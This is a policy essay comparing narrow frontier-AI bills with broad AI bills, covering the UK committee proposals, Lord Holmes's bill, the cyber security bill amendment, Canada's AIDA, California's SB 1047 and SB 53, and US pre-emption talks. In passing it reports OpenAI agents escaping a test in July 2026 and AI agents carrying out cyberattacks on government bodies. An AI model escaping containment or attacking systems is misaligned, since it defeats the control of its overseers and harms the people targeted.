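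A single independent regulator would oversee all this. It would take complaints, set codes of practice and penalize offenders, and according to Rijo it could also remove systems from the market. People who now have to guess which of 13 or more regulators to approach would have one place to go. The committee also wants the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified.

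The committee recommends prohibiting the development or provision of very powerful frontier AI systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems with "the capacity to evade effective human control". It names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. Its witnesses included Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and author of a book on superintelligence, according to a transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

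This broad bill would therefore contain a stricter rule on frontier models than most narrow bills. The business committee's list of ten gaps included the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model, whereas the human rights committee would make some models illegal from the outset. The human rights committee's wording would be as hard to apply in advance as ControlAI's draft ban. A prosecutor might argue that the agents that escaped OpenAI's test in July had already shown a capacity to evade control.

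The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed on 14 November, and three days later ministers had still not published a reply.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes's bill is about as broad as the committee's proposal but much milder. He introduced it in 2023, it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. In its paper *The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, the law firm Kennedys judged the second version unlikely to pass without government support.

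Clause 1 of the 2023 text published by the UK Parliament would create the AI Authority to coordinate other regulators, look for gaps between them, review existing laws, monitor risks across the economy and accredit auditors. The clause gives it no power to approve a model or take one off the market. Under clause 2, the Authority "must have regard to" principles including safety, fairness, transparency and redress, and to the idea that any burden on business should be proportionate to the benefits. This is weaker than a duty to follow the principles, and it applies to the Authority, not to companies.

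Clause 3 covers the supervised trials, known as sandboxes, which would involve real customers. Clause 4 would require companies to have an AI officer and to report on the officer's work and their own use of AI.

Clause 5 contains the strictest provisions. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they had used, and assure it that they had used it all with informed consent. That record would be enormous for a large language model trained on much of the public internet. Regulations could soften the consent rule by treating people as consenting unless they opted out. Suppliers would also have to label AI products and give customers "health warnings", and businesses would have to let in accredited auditors.

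Clause 6 requires the Authority to consult the public over the long term. Clause 7 defines AI broadly enough to cover both chatbots and much simpler programs that make predictions from data, and it sets no compute threshold. The last two clauses cover regulations and commencement.

*AI Regulation Report 2* (Holmes, 2025) matches these clauses to people whom AI already affects, including benefit claimants, job seekers, scam victims and transplant patients. The match is sometimes loose. For example, the report relies on the Authority's monitoring, the principles in clause 2 and public engagement to counter AI-made political disinformation. An Authority with those functions could tell ministers that fake videos were spreading before an election, but it could not make anyone remove them. The bill would do more to identify problems in British regulation than to fix them, at least until ministers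 made strong regulations under it.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's five tests

In August 2025, as the UK government prepared to consult on an AI bill, the Ada Lovelace Institute published five tests for it. The institute wanted AI to be regulated in line with sectors such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The questions in the tests include who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene.

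An airline cannot write its own definition of an airworthy plane, and the authorities can ground an aircraft model after an accident, while an AI company today can largely decide for itself what counts as safe enough. Lord Holmes's bill is broad, but it would do poorly on the question about intervention because clause 1 gives the Authority no power to stop anything. A narrow bill based on the business committee's findings could do well on all three questions if they were asked only about frontier models. The questions support a broad bill when they are also asked about the software that sifts job applications.

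### What the public wants

Supporters of a broad bill often cite opinion polls. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that 72% of people in the institute's research said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points in two years. The figure comes from a survey of about 3,500 UK adults that the institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran in late 2024. It asked what would make people more comfortable with the use of AI, and they could choose several answers from a list. The 72% are therefore people who included laws and regulation among their answers, and some may have cared more about something else. (At the same hearing, Fong credited the figure to an Oxford Internet Institute survey of more than 3,700 people, which he said had found agreement across left and right.)

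Support for particular powers is higher still. Birtwistle reported that at least 88% wanted regulators, and not private companies alone, to have the power to stop harm. Holmes cites the institute's 2025 research, which found 89% support for an independent regulator. Majorities this large make it difficult for a minister to claim that the public wants AI left unregulated.

They are much less informative about scope. Someone who wants a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous product might be satisfied with a frontier regulator that could halt the release of a model, or might be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad advice to teenagers, and would give the same answer in either case. The wording also makes agreement easy, because it mentions no cost or delay and few people will say they would rather let a company decide for itself whether its product is harmful.

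Other answers do lean towards a broad bill. After regulation, Birtwistle said, people most wanted information about decisions that AI makes about them, which a bill on catastrophic risk would not give them. When the institute asked about trade-offs, he said, people put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains, faster innovation and international competition. But Parliament faces a different trade-off, between a frontier law that could pass next year and a wider one that might take three years or fail. A pollster would have to put that choice to people to learn which they prefer.

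## Staged bills, clauses in other bills, and no bill

Parliament has alternatives to passing a single AI bill, whether short or long. It could pass a frontier bill first and others later, add AI powers to a bill on another subject, or pass no AI law and rely on existing law and companies' cooperation. British ministers have lately combined the last two options. They oppose a separate AI bill, but in October 2026 they asked Parliament for powers over AI developers in a bill on cyber security.

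### One bill now, others later

The Tony Blair Institute's September 2024 position paper sets out a detailed plan for legislating in stages. The institute wrote it with academics from Oxford and Cambridge while the new Labour government was drafting a bill on frontier AI. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed, though they did not necessarily endorse every point. Press reports at the time said the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

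The Tony Blair Institute's two conditions for a narrow bill were more money for existing regulators in the next Budget and a dated plan for laws on other risks during the same Parliament. The institute thought the government could deal with discrimination and privacy in other ways, mainly through better-funded regulators with stronger powers, and did not consider them less important than frontier safety. Without the money, that reason for leaving them out of the bill would no longer hold. The institute objected to the name "AI bill" because the bill was only the first stage of the plan, and the name would let ministers present it as the whole job.

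The first stage would itself be gradual. Parliament would set the aims, while government departments and expert bodies would settle technical matters such as which models to cover. At first only well-resourced developers would have duties. The starting point would be the promises 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which included assessing their models' risks and defining which risks would be intolerable. Ministers could impose penalties for a time, using evidence from AISI. A frontier regulator might follow in a later bill, since it would take several years to set up.

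Staging suits a subject that legislators expect to understand better in a few years. In 2024 the institute thought the cyber and biological risks from frontier models were low, and saw no case yet for restrictive rules. The first bill was largely a way for the government to find out more. The risks have since grown. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools needed only five hours to defeat the toughest of AISI's hacking tests. If Parliament had passed the first stage in 2025, ministers could now be tightening an existing law instead of arguing about whether to have one.

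A government that planned to legislate in stages might never get to the later ones. The institute notes that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on the use of data and AI, was supposed to become independent but never did, and believes this made it less effective. Making the centre independent was a much smaller promise than passing a series of Acts.

Britain's first bill never appeared, so whether ministers would have lost interest after passing a narrow Act is untested. But events since 2024 show how easily a timetable could have been lost. By July 2026 the country had a new prime minister, and the government had disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been working on the bill. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that the change put the new administration under pressure to explain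 its funding and strategy for AI and science. The new ministers would have been free to drop a plan that their predecessors had published.

The institute's timetable condition is more exposed to this risk than its funding condition, because MPs can check that the money is in the Budget before they vote for a narrow bill but have to take the timetable on trust. They could reduce the risk by putting dates in the Act. For example, it could require ministers to publish a draft law on automated decisions within eighteen months or explain to Parliament why they had not. Dates in a statute can slip too. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, but it had to change its law to do so, whereas a British minister can drop a published plan without announcing it.

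### A clause in the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been before Parliament for eleven months when the government proposed using it to regulate AI developers. The bill updates 2018 regulations on the security of computer networks and is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water.

Ministers had been considering AI powers since at least early September, when *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October the AI minister told MPs that the government was looking at how the bill could protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister's examples were modest and included reporting near misses and investigating incidents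 so that other organizations could learn from them. The government tabled (formally proposed) its amendment a week later.

The amendment would reach AI developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, the model and its developer could both come under the bill as a critical supplier, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The developer could be anywhere in the world. Ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require them to test their models, and could impose sanctions on those that did not comply.

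Smith criticizes the amendment, and the government describes it more mildly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarizes the aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. The government promised to consult industry and set out further rules in secondary legislation, which ministers make under an Act. It also proposed to share information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, a limit that may reassure companies worried about their secrets.

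Both accounts could be right, because the government described what it planned to do and Smith described what the clause would allow. Smith's account matters more in the long run, since a future minister would have the same powers and might use them differently.

Regulating developers as suppliers would leave gaps. A company that uses a model only internally is not supplying it to a hospital or a power station. The bill might not have covered the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026, unless OpenAI counted as a critical supplier because of its other products. The largest developers would probably count as critical suppliers because so many organizations use their models, but a small company with a model specialized in designing viruses might not.

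The clause could also do little for people who want a broad law. In Parliament, an amendment has to fall within a bill's scope, which is the range of subjects the bill covers. A bill on network security can include powers to deal with AI that hacks into computers, but it could hardly include rules on biased recruitment software or compensation for people wrongly refused a benefit.

Such a bill can still include drastic powers within its scope. Before the government acted, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, had proposed his own clause for the Commons report stage, when MPs consider changes to a bill after its committee has examined it. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. The clause fitted the bill's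 scope because the bill's security rules already covered data centres. But a shutdown order could stop only the copies of a model running in Britain, and closing a whole data centre would also cut off all its other customers.

The government tabled its AI amendment very late in the bill's passage, on 19 October 2026. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), MPs held the main debate in January 2026, examined the bill in committee in February and completed their last two stages, both on 16 June. Two Lords committees, one concerned with the constitution and the other with powers given to ministers, reported on the bill in July. The House of Lords began its committee stage on 1 September.

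The Commons committee had received 40 written submissions, including one from the campaign group PauseAI UK and one from Microsoft, before the clause existed, so none of them covered it. The government tabled the amendment a week before Monday 26 October, which Smith expected to be the only real chance for either House to scrutinize it.

The promised consultation would let companies and campaigners comment on the detailed rules, but MPs and peers could normally only accept or reject those rules, not amend them, because they would be secondary legislation. A day's debate may be enough for a duty to report incidents, but it is very little time to consider a power to inspect and punish foreign companies.

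The advantage of this route is speed. Ministers tabled an amendment seven days after saying they were considering AI powers, whereas the frontier bill promised in 2024 has still not appeared. But the amendment did not settle everything, and a month later the business committee still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of the gaps in British law.

### The minister's case against an AI bill

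At Labour's 2026 conference, Narayan said the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. Breese reported that Narayan was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

The legal claim is too strong. John Buyers, an AI specialist at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can lawfully train a model on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other material without permission, the owners can sue them, but a criminal prosecution is unlikely. Copyright makes training a large model in Britain expensive and legally risky, but does not forbid it. The shortage of energy and data centres is not a legal barrier either, and Britain could end it by building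 more capacity.

More importantly, both arguments are about where companies build a model, but the danger also depends on where the model can act. Breese describes reports that AI agents from American companies carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. A law against building superintelligence in Britain might add little for the reasons Narayan gave, but those reasons don't count against rules for models that companies build abroad and sell here.

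The government can also act without legislation. In his October statement, Narayan said that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 government departments, and announced an urgent extension of the work. Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and a taskforce under Lord Vallance was reporting to the Prime Minister on AI. Better defences help against any attacker, including one using a model whose developer ignores British law, but they don't help someone wrongly rejected for a job by a program.

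AISI, the other main part of this approach, has more than 100 technical specialists. In October it was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan told MPs that the government could not rely only on developers to assess the risks of their own models, but AISI can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. Ministers had spent several weeks in talks with the companies and the US government to "retain" that access, which suggests that it was insecure even without a British AI law.

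### Would a law cost Britain access to models?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a different argument on the BBC on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. He mainly feared that Britain would lose "access to the frontier models" if it took a legal step. He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

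Reynolds opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty because he thought it would be counter-productive. Seven weeks earlier, his government had tabled a clause that, on Smith's reading, would let ministers require developers to test their models. The two positions are compatible, because a power that ministers might use to protect essential services is less demanding than a duty to test every frontier model before release. But since they tabled the clause, ministers evidently believe that Britain can impose some binding requirements without driving companies away and losing access, so the disagreement is about how many to impose.

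Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames "regulatory friction" and treats the figures as a warning against more regulation.

The British figure is weak evidence for that warning. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so such a law cannot have caused the delays. If regulation caused them, it must have been existing regulation, such as data protection law, which would still apply if Britain passed no AI bill. Companies may also have had commercial reasons to launch in America first.

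The EU figure is more useful, because the EU does have a general AI law. The gap between the EU and the UK is four percentage points. Even if the AI Act, which is much broader than any British frontier bill, caused the whole gap, it would have kept about four releases in every hundred from arriving on time.

That number may understate the risk. The percentages combine delays with refusals, so a minor model that arrives a week late counts the same as a leading model that never arrives. Delay can also weaken cyber security. In October somebody using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by 70% of websites, according to the estimate Smith cites. Attackers with similar tools could find such flaws too, and British defenders who had to wait a month for the best model would be at a disadvantage. The EU is also a much larger market than Britain, so a company might put up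 with European rules to keep its European customers but decide that separate British rules were not worth the trouble.

Whether developers would leave Britain therefore depends largely on what the law would demand. Large developers already have to meet requirements in California and the EU, so a British law that required similar documents would give them little reason to leave. The Tony Blair Institute suggested going further and accepting safety tests already done in other countries that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations on AI safety. A power to inspect a model's weights is riskier. The institute warned that if Britain demanded too much access, other countries might demand the same, putting companies' trade secrets at greater risk.

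According to Constantin, officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. A company might well hesitate to show a new model to testers whose findings could stop its release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The figures on delayed releases don't show whether companies would withhold access, because they cover products for customers, not the unfinished models that companies show to testers.

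The Tony Blair Institute proposed keeping AISI out of enforcement. But under the institute's interim plan, ministers would have based penalties on AISI's evidence, so the separation would have mattered little to a company that was fined. With a legal right of access, companies could no longer refuse AISI and keep their British customers, though a company willing to give up those customers could still refuse.

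Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is a good answer to the claim that no country can legislate alone. Britain can set safety standards for cars imported from Japan without having authority over the factories there, and it could likewise bar companies from selling models to British customers without evidence of testing. But Byrne's answer works only if companies find the British market worth the cost of complying.

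Terms of sale would also protect people from some dangers better than others. They could keep a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice off the British market, but they could not protect Britain from a virus that somebody designed with a model sold only in America.

Reynolds's argument has less force against duties on deployers, since a British council cannot move abroad to avoid explaining its benefits software.

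## Does adding subjects help or hinder passage?

Adding a subject to a bill can win over members who care about that subject and would otherwise have voted against the bill. It also brings new opponents and gives members more to debate. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the bill is short of votes or time.

### Votes and time

In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, a bill needs 51 votes to pass, and a bill on frontier AI has 47. Its sponsor adds money for existing regulators, and eight opponents who had complained that the bill ignored everyday harms decide to support it. Three supporters who dislike the cost withdraw their support. The bill now has 52 votes and would pass.

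The sponsor then adds a rule that developers must disclose the copyright works they train on. Sixty members, a majority of the chamber, like this rule, but 44 of them were already going to vote for the bill. Of the other 16, only four like the rule enough to change sides. Eight of the bill's supporters dislike the rule, and seven of them dislike it enough to vote against the whole bill. The addition therefore reduces the total to 49 votes, and the bill fails.

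A poll showing that an addition is popular is weak evidence that it will help the bill pass. The sponsor needs to know how many members would change their vote because of the addition, and in which direction.

Extra subjects also take time, even when they lose no votes. Suppose a bill has four subjects and its sponsor has an 80% chance of settling each one before the session ends. If the chances are independent, the chance of settling all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice they are not quite independent, since a concession on one subject can win agreement on another.

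Legislatures differ in which of the two they lack. Labour won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024, so its ministers had little need to seek more votes there. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents refuse to end debate. The majority party rarely has 60 seats, so a sponsor usually has to offer the other party something.

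### Research on omnibus bills

An omnibus bill is a long bill that covers many subjects. Glen Krutz, a political scientist, studied such bills in the US Congress in *Hitching a Ride* (2001). Congress rarely used them for major legislation in the 1950s but relied on them regularly by the 1980s. A typical omnibus bill has a core that members feel they have to pass, such as a budget. Party leaders attach other measures that might fail by themselves, and members vote on the whole bill. In an earlier article, *Getting around Gridlock* (2000), Krutz found that Congress enacted more major measures when it used omnibus bills more.

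Later work suggests that the practice is even more common than a count of omnibus bills would show. Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson, in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), looked for the text of apparently failed bills inside other laws. They found that more Senate bills became law as parts of House bills than on their own.

Neither finding means that a sponsor can add any subject and expect a better result. Leaders choose what to attach, and they presumably choose measures they expect the main bill to survive. The successes do not include the measures that leaders left out to avoid trouble.

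The effect of adding subjects also depends on the bill's main subject. A government has to pass a budget, but it can easily do without an AI law, as Britain's has. Krutz's work therefore supports adding AI clauses to a bill that has to pass more than it supports adding other subjects to an AI bill. The British government's use of its cyber security bill in October 2026 fits that pattern fairly well.

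Most American state constitutions limit a statute to one subject, and California's adds that the title must express it. In *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006), law professor Michael Gilbert distinguishes two practices that these rules might prevent. In logrolling, groups that are each too small to pass a measure trade votes so that each gets the one it cares about. In riding, someone attaches an unpopular measure to a popular bill, and members accept it to keep the rest. Gilbert argues that courts should allow logrolling and forbid riding, because a trade needs a majority that prefers the package to nothing, while a rider can pass even when most members would rather remove it.

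The rules also make it easier for voters to see what their representatives supported. Neither Congress nor the UK Parliament has a general rule of this kind, although the limits on a British bill's scope have some of the same effects.

### The British bill that grew

Labour's 2024 manifesto made a narrow promise on AI. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for the session, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills did not include an AI bill.

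By February 2025 ministers were delaying the legislation. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration, and a Labour source said the government was reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI firms. The planned bill was still short and confined to frontier models, so adding subjects can't have caused this first delay.

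Peers led by Baroness Kidron, a film director, tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with how organizations share and reuse data, to make AI developers disclose their use of copyrighted material. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) describes this as an attempt to turn the bill into an interim AI framework. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords voted for successive versions of the amendment, once by 272 votes to 125, and the Commons removed each one.

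Peers were preparing to vote yet again on 9 June, according to Hockley's *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (2025). They gave way two days later, and the bill became law that month. The final text had none of the protections they wanted, but it set a statutory timetable for the government to act on the subject, as Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright* explains.

The added subject therefore delayed the data bill by about a month. The bill still passed, because ministers had a large majority in the Commons and the Lords by custom eventually give way to the elected house. The creative industries did not get the duty they wanted, but they did get a deadline and a series of talks with ministers, so an addition can be worth proposing even if it fails.

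During that fight, the government changed its plans for the AI bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, confirmed in June 2025 that the government intended to introduce a "comprehensive" bill in the next session. According to TechMarketView's *UK government delays AI regulation* (2025), it would cover safety and copyright and replace a short bill on large language models that ministers had meant to introduce within months of taking office. The change delayed legislation by at least a year.

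The timing suggests that ministers widened the AI bill partly to get copyright out of the data bill. Offering peers a later chance to legislate on copyright in return for passing the urgent data bill would have been a reasonable trade. But ministers had already decided to delay the AI bill, and widening it also gave them a respectable reason to delay it further.

That November, in an exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), Lord Holmes asked when the government would consult on an AI bill and when it would introduce one. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, would not confirm any timing. When another peer asked about the copyright talks, she replied that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until they finished. Hersey (2025), in *No UK AI bill timeline until copyright discussion complete, minister says*, took this to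 apply to any general AI law. If that is right, a minister told Parliament that copyright was holding up the whole bill. But Lloyd was answering a question about copyright and may have meant only copyright legislation.

The government had added copyright to its AI bill, but the talks didn't produce an agreement. In March 2026 PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that the government's copyright consultation had revealed widespread disagreement with its proposals and that officials no longer expected an AI bill in the King's Speech in May. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister later admitted that neither the creative industry, the technology industry nor the House of Lords had supported the proposals.

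The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Some of what supporters of a broad AI bill want appeared in other bills. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) lists bills touching on cyber security, health data, police reform and facial recognition. The Regulating for Growth Bill would give sandboxes a legal basis, which Lord Holmes had wanted his AI bill to do.

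Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. On 16 July a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where we need to", and by October the AI minister was saying he did not want a bill for its own sake.

Copyright can explain only part of this delay. Ministers began to hesitate before they added copyright to the bill, and the Guardian's account of American pressure fits those months better. Copyright probably did delay the bill between June 2025 and March 2026. But ministers did not return to the short bill after the copyright plan collapsed, though they could have. When Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected an AI law in December, he talked about losing access to American models and did not blame copyright. The change of prime minister may also have mattered.

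Supporters of a narrow bill can still argue that the widening wasted the government's best opportunity, because a short bill introduced in autumn 2024 would have had an enormous majority behind it and no Trump administration to worry about. That is plausible, but ministers had that option for several months and did not take it, which suggests they were less keen on the bill than the manifesto implied.

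### Canada's joined bill

Canada's proposed AI law, AIDA, shows how one subject in a bill can hold up another. The government introduced it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. The first two parts would have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses and set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions.

Opposition parties objected to the combination. That November, the Speaker of the House of Commons ruled that AIDA was different enough from the privacy parts for MPs to vote on it separately at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle. MPs approved both AIDA and the privacy parts in April 2023.

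This is unusually good evidence about votes because it shows that each half had a majority on its own. Justin Trudeau's minority government could have used a package to attract other parties, but it didn't need one at this stage. Joining the subjects had brought AIDA no extra votes, though that might have changed by a final vote.

Combining privacy and AI in one bill did slow its progress. The Commons industry committee had to hear witnesses on both subjects, and AIDA was difficult enough alone because it left basic matters, including which systems counted as "high-impact", to later regulations. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, offered substantial amendments in the autumn of 2023, including rules for general-purpose systems. The committee began going through C-27 clause by clause in the spring of 2024 but got stuck on the privacy parts, where the tribunal was a main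 point of dispute. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation and the end of the parliamentary session, and the whole bill lapsed.

The obvious alternative explanation for the bill's failure is a political crisis. A dispute over government documents had blocked most business in the House since the previous September, so the bill might not have reached a final vote even if the committee had finished its work. But by then the bill had been before Parliament for more than two years. As a separate bill, AIDA would not have had to wait for agreement on a privacy tribunal, although critics might well have delayed it over its own gaps. Including AI also hurt the privacy reforms, because it took up part of the committee's months of hearings.

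The next government, under Mark Carney, said it would not simply revive AIDA in its old form. That makes the Act unlikely to pass later and suggests that its content had lost support, regardless of the other subjects bundled with it.

### California's second attempt

California comes closest to a controlled comparison. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. The legislature passed both by comfortable margins. Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047, so adding subjects to the bill could have helped only by persuading him to sign it.

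Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047's focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might turn out to be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Taken at face value, this was a request for a broader bill.

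SB 53, like the earlier bill, applies only to the largest models and deals only with catastrophes.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Harms | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
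| Before release | No release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published safety framework and a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million for each violation |
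| Other subjects | Whistleblowers; public computing cluster; checks on customers of large computing clusters | Whistleblowers; public computing cluster |

SB 53 dropped only one subject from SB 1047, the duty on operators of computing clusters to check their customers. Nearly every other change made the law milder. If the computation to train a model cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum. More importantly, SB 1047 could have forbidden a release, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they are doing about risk.

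The "false sense of security" can't have been Newsom's decisive objection to SB 1047, or not for long. If his main worry had been that the bill left out small models and everyday uses, he should have found SB 53 just as unacceptable.

Other things changed that year. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on frontier models, and the group favoured transparency in its June 2025 report. Congress considered overriding state AI laws but left them alone, which made a state law more useful. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes. Each of these made a frontier law easier to sign. But the experts and Anthropic both supported a mild law, so the effect of their support is hard to separate from the effect of making the bill less strict.

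California had also dealt with other subjects in separate statutes. The day before vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, similar to the measure that caused so much trouble in the House of Lords. A law on companion chatbots followed two weeks after SB 53. These separate laws may have eased the governor's concern about a narrow frontier law, because it no longer had to be the state's whole policy on AI. A legislature bound by a single-subject rule can still produce a broad package by passing separate bills.

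New York's legislature passed a frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to lower the penalties and bring it closer to SB 53. The bargaining was again mostly over how much to require of the same few companies.

### Trades over state law in Congress

Bargaining has achieved less at the federal level. Most proposed deals involve pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. AI companies want one set of rules in place of fifty. Members of Congress who value the state laws want other subjects added to the bill in return for accepting pre-emption.

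In 2025 House Republicans made the first big attempt to block state AI laws, and they offered almost nothing in return. They put a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws into a budget bill that their party was determined to pass, the kind of bill Krutz described. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that states would lose their protections for children and musicians before Congress had passed its own. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and the budget bill passed without it. Members can therefore remove an unpopular rider from a bill that has to pass if they get a separate vote on it.

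A year later Blackburn was leading talks on a package that would trade a three-year block on state AI regulation for the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age verification system, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorized digital copies of their voice and likeness. Stan (2026) reported the terms on 10 June in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. Free speech groups objected to the package.

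Blackburn's move is the clearest sign in these cases that adding subjects can win a vote, because in 2025 the senator had asked for federal protections first and the 2026 package included them. But that is only one senator, and the additions also gave free speech groups a reason to fight the bill, when they had no particular reason to fight one about frontier models or state law.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released six days earlier, instead offered pre-emption of state laws in exchange for rules on frontier AI. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information until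 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan is one of them, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group said the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The frontier audits were meant to make pre-emption acceptable, but they did not satisfy the people who cared most about frontier safety, and they offered unions nothing in return for the state protections they would lose. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act the following month.

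By September the Senate was working on a similar exchange. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that its draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block certain unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators were Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

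These talks stalled mainly over how strict to be. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, wrote that the dispute was over how far to go on safety. One argument was about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Late that month, Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

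Pre-emption probably made that dispute harder to settle, although it was not the main point of disagreement. A senator who wants stronger rules loses nothing by voting for a weak federal law that only adds to state laws, but if the law replaces them, that vote may weaken the rules already in force in California.

Subjects kept in separate bills still compete for time, so a narrow AI bill could lose its place on the agenda to a narrow bill on something else. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety legislation.

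The election is the main alternative explanation for the failure to agree in 2026. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and Smith (2026) expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). If so, some Democrats may have had good reason to wait for a better deal, whatever the bill contained.

### Evidence that would settle the question

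None of these cases isolates the effect of breadth. The British bill faced American pressure and a change of prime minister, AIDA faced a political crisis, and Wiener's second bill was much milder than the first. There are also far too few cases for these differences to cancel out.

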